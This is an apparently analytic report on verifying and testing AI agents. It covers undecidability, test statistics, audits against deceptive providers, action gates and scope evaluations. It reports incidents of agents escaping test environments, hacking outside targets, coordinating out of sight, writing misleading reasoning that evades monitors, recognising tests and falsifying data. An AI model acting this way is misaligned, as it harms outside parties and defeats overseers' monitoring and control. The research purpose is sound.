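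$$P_M \text{ pays an unapproved account} \iff M \text{ stops}$$

so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For other behavioural properties, the engineer considers an idle program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If the idle program lacks the property, $P_M$ simulates $M$ and then behaves like some program that has it. If the idle program has the property, $P_M$ ends by behaving like one that lacks it.

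Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that needs no simulated machine. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

He also shows that an observer who runs a program for long enough will see any violation of a ban, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that keeps to the ban. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that fulfils it, or failure for every program that doesn't.

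### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. An engineer may still be able to prove something about a particular program, perhaps by an argument that works for no other.

It also does not apply to finite systems. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so within $2^m$ steps it must either stop or start repeating itself, and a checker could find out which by running it for that long. A language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text is finite in this sense. This rarely helps in practice, since 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do in their first $T$ steps must spend about $T$ steps on some of them. A faster checker must sometimes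 be wrong or give no answer.

A verifier often doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. The Linux kernel lets users add small extension programs, but its verifier accepts only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Programmers then write extensions that the verifier can prove safe. This kind of verifier needs a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. The set may include or exclude any other program.

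The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. A test of eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He left out programs that he couldn't classify. Somebody trying to get past a checker, however, would not write programs at random.

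### Arguments that advanced AI cannot be governed

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the halting problem to argue that no program can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. In this argument, containment requires a procedure that decides whether any given program will harm people. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the result applies only to a procedure that must work for arbitrary programs, whereas a company has to contain the one it built. The company also doesn't have to predict harm to prevent it, because a computer with no connection to the bank cannot pay anyone, whatever program it runs. The 2016 paper's other concern, that any communication with a contained superintelligence is risky, seems more serious but has nothing to do with computability.

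*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify that an AGI behaves safely on all inputs if the AGI can carry out any computation. If a system runs whatever program it receives, nobody can predict its behaviour for every input. But an engineer may still be able to prove that the system never pays an unapproved account, if its only route to the bank includes a check of the account. The paper adds, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that some true statements about safety have no proof in a given formal system. The statement a company cares about may not be one of them, and the company can choose a design for which a proof exists.

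Another paper, *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. That is correct for arbitrary programs, but a refund limit is among the easiest rules to enforce. Software between the agent and the bank only has to add up the refunds and refuse any that would exceed the limit.

A runtime monitor that holds each payment until it has checked it doesn't have to predict the payment, because it already has the amount and the account. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) claims that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy, which would be true if the monitor had to predict the action. McCann's own proposal is a gate that holds actions in this way, so his argument applies only to attempts to judge the program that proposes them.

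*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a more defensible conclusion, that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely but do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Undecidability matters most when an agent writes programs in a general-purpose language and a checker has to approve each program from its text alone. Many coding agents could be in this position, but an invoice agent that can only call five tools is not.

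### How much a clean test record shows

Testers do not need a procedure that works for all programs, but they face a limit of their own. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

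If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that supports the claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A company that makes 10,000 payments a month could still see ten bad ones. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, testers need three million clean trials, which would take almost six years at a minute each unless they ran many at once. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The GenCtrl toolkit's guarantees for sampled prompts use the same calculation.

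The bound requires independent trials. Suppose the testers wrote 30 invoices and reworded each one 100 times. If the agent treats all versions of an invoice alike, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is about 10%. Trials are also dependent if the agent keeps notes between invoices, since one misleading note can affect hundreds of later payments. And if the company keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the same 3,000 trials, its clean record is weak evidence of how it will handle new invoices.

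The trials must also come from the same conditions as the agent's later work. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. If the trigger appears in a test with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that it appears in none of $m$ tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The paper proves that the worst-case error of any estimate based only on queries is at least proportional to this probability. For example, a trigger that appears in one test invoice in 10,000 is absent from 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. If it then appears in half of all real invoices, the 0.1% bound is useless for the agent's real work. The trigger might be innocent, such as a new invoice format, or it might be any sign that the agent is no longer in a test.

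### Auditing a model that may change

So far we have assumed that the agent is the same during and after the test. But a company might show the auditor one model and then use another.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies an auditor who measures how much more often a model gives a positive decision to one group than to another. For the invoice agent, this could be how much more often its risk model holds invoices from foreign suppliers than from domestic ones. The company has told the auditor what kind of model it uses. After the audit, it may switch to any other model of that kind, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

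The auditor wants to know how far apart the gaps of two such models could be. Suppose the company's kind of model is so flexible that it can produce any pattern of answers, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. Then

$$\text{largest possible difference} = 2 - (q_1 + q_0)$$

Before any queries, the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. After the auditor has queried a tenth of each group, the range is still 1.8. It depends only on the number of queries in each group, so choosing queries strategically does no better than choosing them at random.

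Godinot and colleagues then tested four less idealised kinds of model on three datasets, across 500 settings in total. The room for manipulation grew with a model's capacity, measured by how well it fit random answers. On the two larger datasets, linear models left the company little room. They did not test language models, which have much greater capacity. Their result describes what a company could do in the worst case, and an auditor who returns later with new queries might well catch the switch.

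A company could also lie during the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who flags a company if its answers look implausible. They prove that a company that knows which answers the auditor finds plausible can always appear both fair and honest, as long as some plausible set of answers is fair. They therefore recommend that the auditor privately collect cases with known correct answers and compare the company's answers with those.

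A company may need to change very few answers to deceive an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company can hide a gap of 0.01 between groups of equal size by changing two of 400 answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the 400, and the company recognises one in five of these checks and avoids lying on it, the auditor catches the company only about 2% of the time.

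They propose that the company answer a much larger set of queries and that the auditor read a sample of the answers. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval hides from the company which answers the auditor reads. In their calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the cases. The doubling may also be too high an estimate. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers that the company falsifies, and a larger set of queries raises that share only because the company falsifies some extra answers in case the sample is unfavorable. The paper proves that this margin is enough for the company to pass with high probability, but not that it is necessary, so a company willing to take more risk could falsify fewer answers.

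Access to a model's internals can help where more queries don't. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to tell whether a company had reported a classifier's real answer or its answer to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Detectors given the classifier's raw score and all its hidden layers averaged roughly 0.7. But more queries helped much more than access did for estimating the gap between groups.

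They also trained detectors to recognise lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data often lowered the score on new kinds. Greater access therefore does not guarantee that a detector will still work when conditions change.

### Proving the gate instead of the model

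Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by leaving the model unverified and proving properties of a gate that every action must pass through. Suppose the gate keeps a running total $s$ of the day's payments and allows a payment of $a$ only if

$$s + a \le L$$

where $L$ is the daily limit. The total starts at zero. An allowed payment leaves it at or below $L$, and a refused payment does not change it, so it can never exceed $L$. Like the proof for Gu and Zhu's harness, this proof by induction doesn't depend on the language model.

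The gate checks structured data, such as an amount and an account number. It never has to determine what the model will do, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. McCann compares this to an operating system, where programs request access to files and the system grants or denies it.

Recent work extends such proofs to more realistic policies. In *Tether* (2026), a language model writes a proof that a policy's guarantees hold over any number of actions, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The model may make mistakes, but Lean will reject a faulty proof. Gates need not make agents much less useful. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a gate called FORGE raised the pass rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%.

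The proof does not establish that the rule is right. A daily limit, for example, still lets a fraudster collect slightly less than the limit every day. McCann concedes that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully, and *Tether* describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone. Engineers can prove that a policy has further properties, such as never paying the same invoice twice, but only if somebody thinks of them.

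Like Gu and Zhu's harness, the gate needs correct data. According to *NOMOS*, a system called VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance, but at each check a language model translates the agent's data into the policy's terms, and that model can make mistakes.

Some effects never reach the gate, and others pass through it unrecognized. *NOMOS* does not cover what an agent may say, so an invoice agent behind such a gate could still send the manager a misleading summary that persuades her to approve a fraudulent invoice. In one of McCann's examples, an agent leaks confidential data by putting it into a web address that it then visits. He argues that a gate would cover this because every visit has to pass through it, but a gate that checks only whether the agent may browse the web will let the address through. To stop the leak, the gate would have to inspect the address or track where the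 data came from.

An agent may also find a way around the gate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof about a gate in that environment would not have covered a route that its designers had overlooked.

### What would settle the disagreement

Rice's theorem is proven, but how much of the harm caused by agents could be prevented by a verified gate is still an open question. Investigators could review a large sample of incidents and record whether each harmful action broke a rule that a gate could have enforced, was allowed by the rules, or bypassed the controls. If most of the actions broke enforceable rules, people who doubt the value of proofs should change their minds. If most were allowed or bypassed the controls, better proofs about gates would help little, and companies would do better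 to improve their rules and the isolation of their agents.

Such a study would need better access than investigators have had so far. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Sceptics would have a weaker case on coding agents if an agent restricted to a language designed for verification did nearly as well on ordinary work as an unrestricted agent. The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals would weaken if a method could detect substituted answers from yes-or-no outputs alone, including on models and manipulations its designers had not seen.

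## Whether scores predict behaviour in deployment

A finance director who pays more for an invoice agent because it has a high governability score expects it to be easier to govern. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts outcomes like how quickly her staff notice a bad payment. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property. Qin and colleagues, Sahoo, and Nian and colleagues have not yet compared their measures with what happens to systems in ordinary use. The best evidence so far covers only whether an agent stays within the scope of its task.

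### Two tests that disagree

In September 2026, two organisations published tests of scope that ranked the same two OpenAI models in opposite order.

OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string called a flag. It planted a second flag in the surrounding systems, which the model had no authority to attack. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the system card, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, so the two figures may come from different effort settings. Astra solved 1.3% of the assigned problems, which implies at least 75 runs. With no attacks in 75 independent runs, Astra's true rate could still be about 4%, which is far below Sol's.

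The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran the other test. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. They ran 100 scenarios five times each and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. No whole number of runs out of 500 gives 6.3%, so the count for Sol probably leaves out a few runs.

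| | OpenAI's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Planted services around the exercise | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| What counts as a violation | A substantial attack on a planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% or 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both organisations switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so they do not explain the reversal. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same UK AISI evaluation for eight models, with rates of 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol.

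The tests probably measure different things. OpenAI's test measures whether a model attacks the infrastructure of its own exercise, and UK AISI's measures whether it attacks strangers. A model could learn not to attack the exercise's infrastructure without learning not to attack strangers.

The violations also require different amounts of skill. In UK AISI's simulation, a model had to overcome several obstacles before it could deliver anything, and many runs ended at one of them. A less capable model can therefore score well because it fails to overcome the obstacles. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, whereas Sol and Astra mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This makes GPT-5.5's score of 0% weak evidence that it respects limits.

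The wording of the task also affects scores. UK AISI's standard instructions listed the networks that were in scope but did not mention the internet. In the ten scenarios that had most provoked the behaviour in early testing, Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. The invoice agent's score could likewise depend on how carefully its instructions were written.

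A third test measures whether models cheat in hacking exercises, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Their cheating rates were almost the same, but of the two, only Sol delivered malicious code in the simulation.

Asking a model what it may do takes less effort than simulating its work, but the answers can be badly misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the record of a real incident in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a person outside its exercise. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the target was a real person. As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let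 it continue its task in a simulation, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm.

### A comparison with live runs

The incident with Mythos 5 happened in July 2026, during UK AISI tests in which agents had access to the real internet. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In the simulation, the rates were 60% for Mythos 5 and 7% for Sol.

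The simulation ranks the two models in the same order as the live runs, and the ratio between their rates is similar, at about nine to one in the simulation and seven to one in the live runs. But UK AISI designed the simulation after the incident and modelled it on cases of this kind, so it did not predict the live results. The comparison is also rough, because the live figures include every kind of out-of-scope action and Sol's rate comes from one run. The absolute rates differ by a factor of two or three. A company choosing between two agents may need only the order, but to decide how many people should watch for alerts, it needs to know how often violations will happen.

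### Goodhart's law

Even a score that predicts well today may stop doing so once people rely on it. Goodhart's law is often summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, selecting the best score also selects good luck. Suppose a developer tests many versions of an invoice agent, which obey stop orders 90% of the time on average, and keeps the version that scored 98%. If half of the variation in scores is noise, and both the noise and the true rates follow normal distributions, the expected true rate of that version is

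$$90\% + 0.5 \times (98\% - 90\%) = 94\%$$

Testing the chosen version again with new cases corrects this error, because the luck does not carry over.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. An agent that asks for approval more often may be easier to govern, until it asks so often that the manager approves every request without reading it.

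The causal variant occurs when someone raises a score without changing what made it informative. For example, longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor, but training a model to pad its reasoning with filler would lengthen the text without giving the monitor any new information.

In the adversarial variant, someone exploits the measure for their own ends. A seller might train its agent on the published test cases, or an agent might look for the test's answers instead of doing the task. The evaluation organisation METR studied the records after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their evaluation was scored. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published capability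 results. It knows of no case that this review missed, but any such case would have gone unnoticed.

Critics of OpenAI suspect that something similar happened during Astra's training. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the results fit a "whack-a-mole approach", in which training removes the failures that the company measures and leaves the underlying problem. Its evidence is that serious flags in simulated coding work fell by about half from Sol to Astra while minor flags barely changed. In OpenAI's current figures, however, minor flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The suspicion could still be right, since training against known failures could reduce both kinds, but this comparison is not good evidence for it.

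### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects no real harm, and so look worse than it would in use. If it suspects a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers and users intend), it may hold back and look better.

Researchers usually measure recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for it. The rates in the rows below use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable.

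| Test | What the reasoning contains | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Awareness of being evaluated | Astra 9.6%, Sol 2.8% |
| Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage | Awareness of being evaluated | Astra 41.1%, GPT-5.5 27.7% |
| UK AISI's scope simulation | A statement that tool results are fabricated | Astra 89%, Sol 24% |
| UK AISI's scope simulation | A suspicion that this is a test of alignment | Mythos 5 2% |

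Apollo, an outside organisation that tested Astra before its release, found that the rate rose to 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. When Apollo gave it a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless considers low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

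How much recognition could hide depends on how common it is. Let $r$ be the observed rate of misbehaviour and $q$ the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If it never misbehaves in those runs, its rate in the others is

$$r_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{r}{1 - q}$$

With $r = 0.17\%$ and $q = 50\%$, the rate is 0.34%, far below Sol's 36%. With $q = 99\%$, it is 17%. The result depends heavily on how often a model recognises a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of recognition could lie anywhere between the rate of unprompted mentions and 45%.

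OpenAI also compared its two models on only the coding tasks where neither showed awareness in writing. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so written awareness is unlikely to explain its better result, though silent recognition remains possible.

Astra may have attacked in UK AISI's test because it thought the targets were fake. It sometimes gave this as its justification, and some of the flaws it found in the simulation were real, but others were not. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, so its doubts may have been an excuse. An earlier, less realistic version of the test produced attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%), compared with 29.2% in the later version. The rate would be expected to fall with greater realism if Astra attacked only when it recognised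 the simulation, although UK AISI may have changed more than the realism.

Progress is hard to judge when models can recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But these newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement was due to better alignment.

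Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, in April 2026 researchers put the AI assistant OpenClaw into an isolated environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The assistant identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### What the incidents reveal

Real incidents show whether people could observe, control and audit an agent in practice. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them.

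The records were good enough for METR to establish afterwards that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, METR found. The system might have scored quite highly on a measure of auditability, even though nobody used this evidence in time to stop the attack.

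In a second case, according to Help Net Security, the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read both public and non-public files. The agent gained access on 18 June, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval includes the time needed to notice the access and trace it to the agent, plus any delay in reporting it. Someone who wanted to shorten it would need to know how long each step took.

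In its own incident, UK AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of an alert. This is a good result for human control, but the hour excludes the time between an agent's first out-of-scope action and the alert, which may have been long. The instructions may have contributed to the incident, as OpenAI notes that UK AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

Complete records do not help a monitor that accepts a false explanation. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote reasoning that wrongly justified its actions. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's analysis found that this reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the behaviour. A test that checks only whether the reasoning mentions an action would miss this problem.

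Incidents alone cannot validate a score because they include only failures. UK AISI's incident is unusually informative because the institute also reported how many runs had gone as intended. For the other incidents, nobody has published earlier governability scores to compare with what happened.

### Can better tests solve the problem?

Defenders of testing can reply that developers know about these problems and can design tests to avoid them, for example by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI built two of its tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second model blocked an action and the tested model was supposed to accept the decision. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the tested model met a warning or an access restriction during an office task. Sol worked around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also took half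 the prompts in its fixed sets of jailbreaks from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

Astra respected limits better than Sol in these tests, as it did in the planted-flag test, so the tests have some convergent validity. Holding a test back also makes it unlikely that Astra had memorised the right responses, though it does not make the test's scenarios representative of deployment. But OpenAI designed all of these tests, and they may share its assumptions about what a violation looks like. In UK AISI's simulation, which OpenAI did not design, Sol respected limits better than Astra.

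Another method is to keep changing the test set, but building new tests can take months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The network tested ability, and tests of scope may stay useful for longer, but an institute that needs months to build each test will struggle to keep up with developers.

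A developer can also leave a signal out of training so that the model has no direct incentive to fake it. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's chain of thought. Even so, Astra's control over that text increased during training, and the text became less useful to monitors. Researchers therefore still have to check regularly that an untrained signal works, even though it is better protected than a trained one.

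Tests based on real work are less artificial. OpenAI's coding simulation starts from past conversations with its employees and has the new model write the next turn. When a judge model had to pick the original from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. The simulation is quite realistic, but OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers. A finance department would learn more from a simulation that used its own old invoices.

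### A study that could check the scores

Researchers could test predictive validity by scoring agents before companies deploy them and then measuring how well people govern them in use. Each unit of the study would be one agent paired with one oversight team, because the same agent could get a different result with a different team. Before deployment, the researchers would record the agent's scores for monitorability, response to stop orders and auditability, and deposit them with an outsider so that nobody could revise them.

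Over the next six months, the researchers would plant faults at random times without warning the team. For an invoice agent, these might include a duplicate payment, a changed bank account and a forged approval, all of which the bank could reverse. They would then measure three outcomes:

- **Time to detect:** from the start of the fault until a person notices it.
- **Time to stop:** from the start of the fault until the agent can do no further harm.
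- **Share reconstructed:** how many of the known events an independent auditor can establish from the records alone.

Some faults would go unnoticed for the whole study. Leaving them out would flatter the worst teams, so the researchers should count them as lasting at least until the study ended. To see how well a score $s$ predicts the time to detect $T$, they could take pairs of deployments and calculate how often the one with the higher score was faster:

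$$C = P(T_i < T_j \mid s_i > s_j)$$

$C$ would be about 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The study would need many deployments, since researchers could learn little about other companies from even a hundred faults at one company. They would need about 29 deployments to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and an outcome, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

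The scores should also predict outcomes better than simpler measures do, such as team size or how long the bank holds a payment. Each score should predict its own outcome better than it predicts the others. If the auditability score predicted the time to stop as well as it predicted the share reconstructed, it might be measuring only how well the company is run.

To test for Goodhart's law, the researchers could publish half of the test cases at the start, keep the rest secret and score a new group of agents a year later. If the published half now predicted behaviour in deployment less well but the secret half did not, developers had probably trained or selected their agents on the published cases. The researchers would also need to check whether agents recognised the planted faults, for example by mixing them with real mistakes from the company's past.

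Even a successful study would mainly validate the scores for ordinary faults, such as duplicate payments. It would provide less evidence about agents that try to avoid detection, like those in the 2026 tests that used fake identities and misleading explanations. The researchers could include a smaller set of trials in which an agent is told to hide its actions, but they would have to isolate these trials from the company's real accounts. Again, the trials would not show how an agent behaves when nobody has told it to hide.
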